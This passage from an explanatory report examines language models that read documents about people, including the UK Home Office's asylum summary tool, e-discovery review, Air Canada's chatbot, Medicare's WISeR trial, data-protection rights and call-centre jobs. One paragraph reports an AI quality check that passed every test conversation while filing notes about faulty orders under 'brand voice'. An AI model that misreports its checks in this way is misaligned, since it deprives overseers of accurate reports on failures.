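People label a small sample by hand to estimate r and f. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, it correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar, so r was 87.1 per cent and f was 3.2 per cent. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. If the model labelled 10 per cent of pairs as similar, the corrected share would be (10 − 3.2) ÷ (87.1 − 3.2), or 8.1 per cent.

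The correction works only if the error rates in the sample hold for the whole collection. None of the hand-labelled pairs consisted of two comments written by people, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

The method is very fragile when targets are rare. In the ten-million example, the formula gives the right answer of 100 targets if f is exactly 0.1 per cent. If the hand-labelled sample gave an estimate of 0.099 per cent, the answer would be about 205, and at 0.101 per cent it would fall below zero. Estimating f that precisely would require about 38 million hand-labelled irrelevant messages, more than the collection contains.

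*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the results also become unstable when r and f are close together. An alternative, PPI++, adjusts the model's overall count by the average difference between human and model labels in the sample. Neither method identifies which documents the model got wrong, so neither helps a person whose message the model wrongly flagged.

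In research, Baumann and colleagues found that the correction methods they tested reduced false discoveries to the intended level but raised the share of real effects that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false discoveries to around 10 per cent.

The formula has nothing to correct if the model flags no documents. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality check reported no failures in 100 test conversations, while people reading the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the model behind the check wrote 114 notes about faulty orders or confirmations. It filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its rating form had no category for such problems. The part of the system that decided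 whether a conversation passed did not use the ratings.

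## Whether human checks catch the errors, and who pays for the rest

People reading the Singapore brand's conversations found defects that its automatic check had passed. Institutions that use a model to read documents about people usually promise this kind of human check, often called a "human in the loop", in which a person must review the output or make the decision it informs. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave that assurance about its contracts, and the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, gives it about a tool that summarises asylum interviews. Campaigners and two members of Parliament have made much of that tool's record public.

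The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker has to read it, weigh it against the other evidence and decide whether the claimant may stay in the country. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript into a short document for the caseworker. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in claimants' home countries. Both run on the language model GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group published in October 2026.

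### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the summaries. Sixty caseworkers used them in the first trial and 45 in the second, while a comparison group of 15 worked without them each time. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Those with summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32 per cent) less to review a transcript, which implies roughly 49 minutes rather than 72. The caseworkers reported these times themselves, and the Home Office chose the two participating offices because they were available.

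Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. Reviewers later checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without summaries.

The finding about quality is weaker than it sounds because caseworkers in the pilot saw only summaries that a specialist had approved, so the comparison cannot show what a caseworker does with a bad one. Even so, about six of the 26 people who answered the survey after the first trial were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42 per cent of respondents thought they contained the right amount of information. The evaluation recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout and evaluating the tools again afterwards.

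### Live use since April 2026

The summaries went live on 27 April 2026, without the specialists' filter. Home Office experts checked 203 of them between April and July, and 22 per cent failed, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the Electronic Immigration Network, which publishes immigration-law news.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the details from Home Office replies to freedom of information requests. Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed. Any summary that fails or raises a query goes to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that had one failed it. These confirmed failures are 54 per cent of the summaries reviewed twice and 15 per cent of all 203. If the experts chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate is probably between 11 and 20 per cent, which is still above the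 pilot's 9 per cent.

But the two rates come from different marking schemes. In the pilot, missing information was enough to get a summary removed. The experts who mark live summaries score relevance, which covers whether the most important facts are left out, but a summary cannot fail for low relevance alone. A live summary fails only if it is no use for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. The live rate may therefore exclude many omissions that the pilot's specialists would have counted.

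Open Rights Group calculates that the experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced in those months. The Home Office has not disclosed the total, so the group assumed one summary for each of the roughly 17,500 cases the department handles a month. Leaving out April, when the tool ran for only a few days, would raise the share to about 0.4 per cent. At a 15 per cent failure rate, the department's own experts would reject 1,500 of every 10,000 summaries.

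Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The experts confirmed 30 failures in a tiny sample, so caseworkers either overlooked most of the bad summaries or noticed them and didn't report them. The number of reports doesn't show which happened, but it doesn't support the idea that people are catching the errors.

There are even fewer checks on the policy search tool. In April a minister told Parliament that experts were still testing it, but in August the next minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that testing had stopped. She also wrote that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim".

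### The ministers' defence and the case for suspension

Alex Norris, Turley's predecessor, defended the summaries in a written answer the day after they went live (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). Norris wrote that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding one. Regular quality checks assess whether the caseworker considered every document submitted. A spokesperson later told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

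If caseworkers do read everything, a faulty summary should do little harm. But Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved came from reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That may go too far, since someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster, and the Home Office designed the summaries partly for caseworkers returning to a case. But the pilot recorded how long caseworkers took, not how much of the transcript they still read. The regular quality checks don't cover the summary itself either.

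Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, protect the claimants already affected and commission an independent audit, and it wants the borders inspectorate to investigate. It commissioned a legal opinion from three barristers, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that they concluded claimants have a common-law right to know that AI is being used and to receive the summary, and that not telling them is probably unlawful. The barristers also warn that a caseworker who relies on a summary may decide a claim on a material error of fact, or without considering important evidence, and either could make the decision unlawful. A campaign group paid for this advice and it does not bind any court, but the argument about fairness does not depend on any particular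 error rate.

The group's argument against the efficiency claim is less persuasive. It found that monthly initial asylum decisions since April were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. The summaries evidently haven't prevented the slowdown, but staffing and the mix of cases could explain both changes.

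Suspension would also give up the time the summaries save. If the saving of 23 minutes held for 17,500 cases a month, it would free about 6,700 hours, or the work of some 45 full-time caseworkers. Bringing back the pilot's filter would probably use up all of that time, because a specialist would often need more than 23 minutes to compare each summary with a long transcript. Showing the summary to the claimant would take much less staff time. Claimants may already correct the record of their own interview, and they know better than anyone what a summary of it leaves out.

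Outsiders have had little success getting more evidence. In June 2026 the UK's information regulator upheld the Home Office's refusal to release material about how it evaluated the pilots, accepting exemptions for policy-making and for information given in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for information while it plans next year's inspections. The inspectorate had already found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools varied.

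### Why a reader cannot see what a summary leaves out

Suppose a man says on page 6 of his transcript that he fled because soldiers burned his village, and on page 38 that an officer later came to his uncle's house and asked for him by name. The second fact may decide his asylum claim, because it suggests that someone is looking for him in particular. A summary that mentions only the village would still read well, and a caseworker couldn't tell from it that page 38 matters.

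An invented fact is easier to catch than an omission, because the reader has something specific to look up. The pilot summaries made even that difficult, because the designers left out page references to keep the tool simple. References would help a caseworker confirm what is in the summary, but finding omissions would still require reading the whole transcript, which is the work the summary was meant to reduce. Lawyers have the same problem with discarded documents, which cost far more to check than flagged ones.

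A mistake in a summary can also make an honest claimant look dishonest, because caseworkers test a story partly by comparing different accounts of it. If the summary wrongly dates a March arrest to May and the claimant's written statement gives March, the caseworker may think the claimant contradicted themselves.

Some omissions only show up across many cases. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman took the care records of 617 people from a London council, made copies with the person's sex changed, and had models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly than women's, using words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker reading a single Gemma summary, however carefully, could not have noticed the pattern.

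### Experiments on people checking machines

People often follow bad advice even when they have the source in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

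Training does not seem to prevent this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half of the doctors could consult error-free advice from a language model, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors with error-free advice scored about 85 per cent for diagnosis, compared with about 73 per cent for those with the flawed advice.

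The order of work may matter more. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, and showed them a supposed AI system's view either before or after they made up their minds. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when it came first. If caseworkers use the asylum tool's summary to get to know a case, they are working in the riskier order. Something similar may have happened to the expert in the Redgrave study, who changed his mind about ten documents after reading the model's reasons.

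The evidence is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants deferred to an algorithm no more than they deferred to the same advice from a human expert. But a caseworker who trusts a summary as much as a colleague's note may still not check it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. These losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

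None of these experiments involved asylum caseworkers, and most tested recommendations, which the asylum summaries do not contain. A summary may sway its reader less than a recommendation would, but it is harder to resist because the reader sees no opinion to disagree with.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make faulty software look safe. He would require agencies to prove that their form of oversight works before they use the software. Airports already collect this kind of evidence with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. The Home Office could run a similar trial on closed cases by removing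 an important fact from some summaries and counting how many caseworkers put it back.

### Lawsuits, where the other side can complain

An error that the checker misses harms someone. Whether the institution has to make up for that harm depends on whether the affected person knows about the error, can compare the source text with the model's output, and has some way to force the institution to act. Litigants are better placed than most in all three respects because they have lawyers and a judge who can order another search.

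Opposing parties do not always get to see the results of human checks. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the company disclosed that a model was making the final decisions on which documents were responsive and that people were checking samples of both responsive and non-responsive documents. The plaintiffs asked for the results of those checks, including the estimated share of discarded documents that were relevant, the error rate and the number of people checking. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, a note for the law firm Paul Hastings, explain that the judge refused on 30 June 2026 because LinkedIn had disclosed enough under the terms the two sides had agreed, and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what they received.

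That makes a deficiency hard for the plaintiffs to prove, because the figures they wanted are the most direct evidence of one. They would need other evidence, such as a reply to an email that LinkedIn never produced. A claimant who has to prove an error in a summary without seeing the summary has much the same problem, but doesn't have the other side's documents to work from.

Two days later, a court in the same district was more demanding. The Federal Trade Commission was suing Uber and had objected to how narrowly the company was selecting documents. Uber's reviewers had trained the older kind of review software by labelling documents, and the court ordered a random sample of the training documents they had tagged as non-responsive. Berman and colleagues explain that the sample would show how the reviewers had trained the software. If the reviewers had rejected documents that the Commission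 was entitled to, the software would have learned to reject similar ones throughout the collection.

The order is hard to apply directly to a language model, which may start from a written instruction with no training set. The closest equivalents are the instruction and the documents lawyers used to test it. Berman and colleagues advise firms to treat instructions as lawyers' confidential work, but note that courts have not settled whether the other side may see the instructions or the model's written reasons.

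American courts have a separate remedy when one side accidentally hands over confidential legal advice. Under the federal rules, the sender can notify the recipient, who must promptly return the document, destroy it, or set it aside until a judge resolves any dispute. The sender normally keeps the right to confidentiality if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly once it found out. A judge can also order in advance that the sender will not lose that right by disclosing documents in the case, and the order also applies in other state and federal courts.

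This protection matters a great deal to a firm using a model, because the model may release thousands of files before anyone spots a pattern of errors. The recipient still knows what they have read, however. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), decided before the current rule came in, the defendants had used keywords to screen for confidential files and let 165 through. They had not tested the keywords on a sample and had given up an agreement that would have let them recover such files. Because they could not prove they had been careful, the Maryland court ruled that they had lost the right to keep the 165 confidential. The loss fell on the party that had failed to check its own software, which seldom happens elsewhere.

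### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy, on a page linked from the chatbot's reply, ruled out claims after travel.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$812.02,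 including about C$650 in damages and C$125 in fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts, but it matters because the company had tried to leave the cost of the error with the customer. Moffatt could shift that cost back to the company because he had a screenshot of the conversation and access to a tribunal cheap enough to make a few hundred dollars worth claiming. Most people would not pursue such a claim. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same wrong answer, each loses C$650, and 20 of them win awards like Moffatt's. The company pays about C$16,000, and the other 980 customers lose C$637,000 between them. The company would then have little financial reason to spend much on fixing the chatbot.

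A wrong label in a support queue is harder for a customer to challenge than a wrong answer. If a model files a complaint about a dangerous charger under "delivery" and closes it, the customer knows only that nobody helped. They cannot tell whether anyone read the message, and they have no false statement to show as evidence.

### Medicare's payment for refusals

Since January 2026, a six-state trial called WISeR has put private companies in charge of reviewing some claims on Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The trial covers more than a dozen procedures, including some spinal injections and nerve stimulators. A doctor can ask for approval in advance (prior authorisation) or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The companies may use AI to read the requests and medical records.

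The WISeR companies do not pay claims, but Medicare's regular contractors deny any claim for which a company refused authorisation, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. The contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, whereas the companies receive a share of the spending they avert.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes how the agency, which runs Medicare, calculates the payment for a refused authorisation. CMS starts with the average regional price of the procedure, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. The company earns nothing for an approval, and it loses the payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request and gets it approved, or if an appeal succeeds. It gets at most one payment per patient and procedure, so it cannot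 earn more by refusing the same request repeatedly, and it bears the cost of processing every resubmission.

A little algebra shows how well these rules discourage wrongful refusals. Let P be the payment for a refusal that stands, c the cost of handling a challenge and q the share of wrongful refusals that doctors or patients get overturned. The average gain to the company from a wrongful refusal is:

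(1 − q) × P − q × c

This gain is positive whenever q is less than P ÷ (P + c). If a payment were $100 and a challenge cost $25 to handle, the company would gain from wrongful refusals as long as people overturned fewer than 80 per cent of them. CMS can push the gain below zero with audits, lower quality scores and expulsion from the trial, but whether it does depends heavily on how often it checks.

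In private Medicare Advantage plans, the nearest comparison to WISeR, patients seldom contest refusals. KFF, a health research organisation, found that people appealed 11.7 per cent of the authorisation requests these plans refused in 2023, and that 81.7 per cent of the appeals at least partly succeeded, so fewer than one refusal in ten was even partly overturned. People probably appeal the strongest cases, so most of the other refusals may have been correct. WISeR should be better at correcting mistakes because doctors can resubmit requests as often as they like and speak to a clinician, but the doctor's office has to do that work unpaid.

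WISeR also requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, though the clinician works for the company that earns the fee. The value of such a review depends on how long the clinician spends on it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a simple matching program to help reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. CMS does not say in its description of the payments how long a WISeR clinician should spend on a review.

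The trial started badly, mostly for reasons that have little to do with how well a model reads. Hanson's *Newsweek* article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies in the first three months. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the promised three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. Innovaccer missed the opening date for its online portal in Ohio, then missed an extended deadline. CMS questioned the decisions themselves only in its letter to Virtix Health, in Washington state, which cited "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the rules. Genzeon and Zyter blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

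EFF obtained the letters through a lawsuit. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for EFF that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages showed widespread delays and refusals and included reports of harm to patients. Hanson cautions that the letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. The best evidence of delay is an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals. It found that procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone, and that hospitals had hired staff to handle the paperwork. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, doctors and patients interviewed by Tahir (2026) called the trial "horrendous".

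The payment rules handle delays worst. When a patient waits six weeks and then wins, the company loses its fee and pays for the extra processing. But the patient isn't compensated for six weeks of pain, nor the hospital for its extra staff.

| Setting | Does the affected person know? | What can they see? | What can they make the institution pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lawsuit | Usually, if the sides agreed to disclose the software | The documents handed over, and sometimes a sample of those rejected | A new search, lost confidentiality or a penalty from the judge |
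| Customer chatbot | Once they learn the real policy | The whole conversation, if they saved it | A refund or damages |
| Medicare trial | They learn of the refusal if a letter arrives | The medical records, through their doctor | The company's fee for that refusal |
| UK asylum summaries | No | The interview record, but not the summary | A successful appeal, which may never reveal the summary |

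The plaintiff in the first row sees the documents the model selected but not the full set it read. The asylum seeker in the last row has the record the model read but not what it wrote. Finding an omission requires comparing what the model read with what it produced, so neither of them can do it with what they have. The plaintiff can at least ask a judge for the remaining documents, because the plaintiff knows they exist.

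### Rights to see and correct the data

European data-protection law offers some of what the asylum seeker lacks. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, people can obtain the data an organisation holds about them. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The right to completion is useful here because it covers a summary that contains no false statement but leaves out page 38. The UK kept both rights when it left the EU.

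The EU's Court of Justice considered similar files in *YS and Others* (2014), in which applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for the internal notes where caseworkers analysed their applications. The court held that the facts about an applicant in those notes were personal data but the legal analysis was not. An asylum summary consists largely of facts about the claimant, so it should count as personal data, which people can see and correct.

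A right of access is little use to claimants who do not know that the summary exists. The organisation also has a month to reply, or up to three for a complex request, and by then the caseworker may have decided the claim. UK law lets the Home Office withhold data if releasing it would be likely to harm immigration control, although it is hard to see how showing claimants a summary of their own words could do that.

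### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Such decisions are allowed in some cases, such as when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents, but the person must then have safeguards. For decisions based on a contract or consent, these include the right to have a human step in, to give their view and to contest the result.

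The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 limits how far an organisation can avoid these rules by having an employee approve the output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision, but the German court that referred the case found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have owed the woman an explanation, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank did not know how the score worked.

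In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that a person must receive an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A complex formula would not be enough. The case concerned a woman who could not get a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check.

This reasoning could easily cover a WISeR refusal if European law applied and the clinician's review were nominal, because the regular contractor follows the company's decision. The asylum summary is a harder case because it gives no score and recommends no outcome, so a court might see it as preparation for a decision rather than a decision itself. Claimants' better argument is that a caseworker who reads nothing else draws strongly on the summary in every finding of fact. A label such as "account inconsistent" would be much more like SCHUFA's score.

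British courts may take account of *SCHUFA* but do not have to follow it, because the ruling came after the UK left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also rewrote Article 22 for the UK, so organisations there may now take most serious decisions by software alone, provided they tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. The older, stricter approach now applies mainly to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, and asylum claims contain a lot of such data.

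The Act treats a decision as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. This is better than accepting a bare signature as human involvement. But if a caseworker was meaningfully involved, the claimant gets none of the new safeguards, including being told about the decision, even if the caseworker worked from a faulty summary. To get them, the claimant would have to show that the caseworker had relied on the summary alone, and only the Home Office could know how much of the transcript the caseworker had opened.

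## What happens to jobs in customer support and legal review

A Home Office summary saves a caseworker 23 minutes of reading. Caseworkers also interview claimants and decide claims, so they would still have plenty to do even if the summaries were perfect. Contract lawyers who label documents in lawsuits and support agents who work through customers' messages spend far more of their day reading. If cheap reading by models eliminates jobs, the losses should appear early in those two occupations.

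Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that customer support would be "totally gone", a prediction that Sellers (2026) revisits in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the reasoning behind this view. The argument is that there is a fixed "lump of calls to answer", and a person costs $2 to $10 a call while a model will cost pennies, so each call a model answers leaves one fewer for a paid worker.

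The opposing view is that the amount of work can grow as it becomes cheaper to do. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. A firm that can answer messages cheaply may offer help it used to ration, and a litigant may search files that were once too expensive to open. On this view, people move to harder cases as the model takes the simple ones. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is already "fueling" the growth of call centres.

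The number of support staff needed depends on how many messages arrive, what share of them reaches a person, and how long each of those takes. For example, a support desk that gets 10,000 messages a week and spends ten minutes on each needs about 44 full-time staff. If a model closes 40 per cent of the messages by itself and helps staff resolve 15 per cent more of the others per hour, the desk needs about 23 people, and messages would have to rise by 92 per cent to keep all 44 employed. But if the model takes the easy messages, the rest might take 15 minutes each without the model's help. The desk would then need about 35 people, and a 28 per cent rise in messages would keep all 44 employed.

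### What a model does with a support queue

When a customer writes that a charger gets hot, a model can label the message by topic, language and urgency and send it to the team that handles faulty products. It can also summarize the customer's earlier messages and orders for the support agent and draft a reply. If the firm allows it, the model can send the reply, pay a refund and close the case without any employee reading the message.

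*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes customer support at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site in China, in early 2024. Taobao was getting about 400,000 requests a day for help after a purchase. A chatbot first looked up the customer's orders and offered solutions from a fixed list. If that failed, the customer could reach a human agent in the same window. For some agents, a language model displayed a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution, which the agent could send with one click, edit or ignore.

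A support case may be closed before the customer's problem is solved. Taobao's customers came back about the same problem within three days after 38 per cent of the chats its agents handled. A firm that counts only closed cases will overestimate how many staff it can do without.

Customers who have already argued with a chatbot may reach the agent in a worse mood. In a South Korean survey reported by Lee (2026) in *S. Korea*, 63.1 per cent of call-centre workers had faced complaints about their workplace's AI systems. One worker described spending an extra hour processing calls after shifts. These findings fit the prediction that people will move to harder work, though its supporters have a different kind of harder work in mind.

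### Scoring every call

Software that reads customers' messages can also read staff replies. Until recently, supervisors could check very few of them. *How AI Is Changing Call Center Quality Control*, an industry article, gives the example of a centre with 100 agents and 30,000 calls a week. Its two reviewers each score 20 calls a day, so together they review 200 a week. That is 0.67 per cent of the total, or an average of two of each agent's 300 calls.

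Vendors now offer to score the other 298. AmplifAI's *Call Center Quality Assurance Software*, for example, transcribes and scores every call, chat and email, and sends the low scores to coaching. It grades each piece of a person's ordinary work, whereas office software like Aware's looks mainly for trends and misconduct.

Scoring every call could be fairer to staff. If a good agent handles nine in ten calls well and a reviewer checks eight of them a month, the sample will include at least two bad calls in almost one month in five. The agent's score may depend more on luck than on skill, and scoring every call would remove most of that luck.

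Scoring every call would also multiply the mistakes. If the reviewer or the software wrongly fails 1 per cent of calls, an agent with two checked calls a week gets about one unfair mark a year, while an agent with 300 gets three a week. The unfair marks may also be unevenly spread. If the software transcribes a particular accent badly, agents with that accent will keep getting low scores, and scoring more of their calls won't correct this.

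According to an interview from the DeGroote School of Business at McMaster University in Canada, an employer that records everything can also produce real evidence against anyone it wants to discipline, because even the best agents make mistakes. Arbitrators who see this evidence often don't recognise that the employer singled the worker out. A manager who checked only two calls a week would have had to search for such evidence.

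Employers were monitoring call-centre staff before language models existed. In a 2023 case study, Cracked Labs' *Data at Work* described software that can record all calls, award points for approved behaviour and assign the next task based on a worker's past performance. OPB's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026) covers LanguageLine Solutions, an interpreting company whose parent, Teleperformance, is one of the largest call-centre operators. Teleperformance reached an agreement on surveillance with a federation of unions after being accused of trying to watch staff in their homes.

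In a survey of nearly 3,000 US call-centre workers, most reported many kinds of AI tools at work, including tools for scheduling, training and evaluation. Ameenah Salaam cited the survey in a statement for the Communications Workers of America as evidence that the tools increase stress. The union helped run the survey and recruited respondents from its own members, so the survey is better evidence of which tools employers use than of how those tools affect workers. Stress seems to depend a good deal on how managers use the information they collect. *Making call center jobs better*, a report on another survey, links lower stress to monitoring that is used to train staff rather than punish them.

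### Two studies of agents with an AI assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides the best-known evidence on productivity. It followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company as the company introduced an assistant that used an early version of OpenAI's GPT models to suggest replies during customer chats. Most of the agents never received the assistant. The company rolled it out gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not.

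Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 per cent more, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their chats fell a little. An agent with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as one with more than six months and no assistant. Agents also kept some of the gain when the software broke down, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. Customers were more polite, and fewer new agents quit.

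Taobao's trial is a useful check because Alibaba randomly chose which agents got the assistant. All 5,940 agents in the trial had been in the job for less than a year.

| | Software company | Taobao |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 15% more problems resolved an hour | Problem identified 7.9% sooner, chats 1.1% shorter |
| Average quality | Slightly more chats resolved | Higher ratings, no change in repeat contacts |
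| Weakest agents | About 30% more problems resolved an hour | Largest gains in ratings |
| Best agents | Small gain in speed, small loss of quality | Lower ratings, more repeat contacts |

The Taobao figures look small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant, rather than just having access to it, shortened chats by 4.1 per cent, which is still only 19 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. Agents may spend much of their time waiting for a seller or getting a refund approved, and a quicker diagnosis doesn't shorten either.

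In both studies, the best agents did worse work with the assistant. The researchers at Taobao suggest that the assistant interrupted them. Agents there handled two or three chats at once, and the best agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer before returning.

Neither study measured the effect on jobs. A 15 per cent productivity gain means the same number of problems takes 13 per cent fewer hours, but the company might respond by hiring fewer people, answering more customers or taking on more novices now that they learn faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on how many people the company wanted to employ. Both tools are old and left the reply to a person. Software that closes cases alone could affect staffing much more than these results suggest.

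### Where call-centre jobs are falling and growing

Global call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Revelio's year-on-year comparisons, which go back to 2009, show a decline in each of the last eight quarters and none in the 62 before that. The latest decline was the steepest. The fall began in rich countries.

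The firm's comparison with other office work is more informative than the total. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT appeared, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while other white-collar employment kept growing, so a general slump cannot easily explain the difference. Other possible causes include better self-service websites and the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

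For people in those countries, a call centre was often a way into office work. Revelio found that only 10.8 per cent of the workers who move on have so far reached the better jobs that optimists expect, in technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

In the Philippines, by contrast, contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This need not contradict Revelio, because employment can fall worldwide but rise in the Philippines if companies in rich countries close their own call centres and send some of the work to Manila.

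AI may even encourage that move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade across borders when language is less of an obstacle. An earlier study found that automatic translation on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. The assistant also improved the English of the software company's international agents.

Economist J.C. Punongbayan, writing in the Straits Times, warns against reading too much into the Philippine total, because firms may have cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more people without AI. The wider outsourcing industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. He attributes this partly to an unrealistic original target, which would have required growth of 9.6 per cent a year when the industry was growing by 3.7 per cent. American proposals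 to bring call centres home could also reduce hiring, independently of AI.

Managers' accounts suggest that most firms are reducing support staff by attrition. In October 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) asked 321 heads of customer service about their staffing. It found that 20 per cent had cut agents because of AI, while 55 per cent had kept staffing stable and handled more customers. By April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31 per cent had made or planned AI-driven layoffs up to March 2027, and that 85 per cent were giving agents wider duties. CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* adds that 63 per cent were reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who left. This avoids dismissals but leaves fewer openings for new applicants.

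### Young workers

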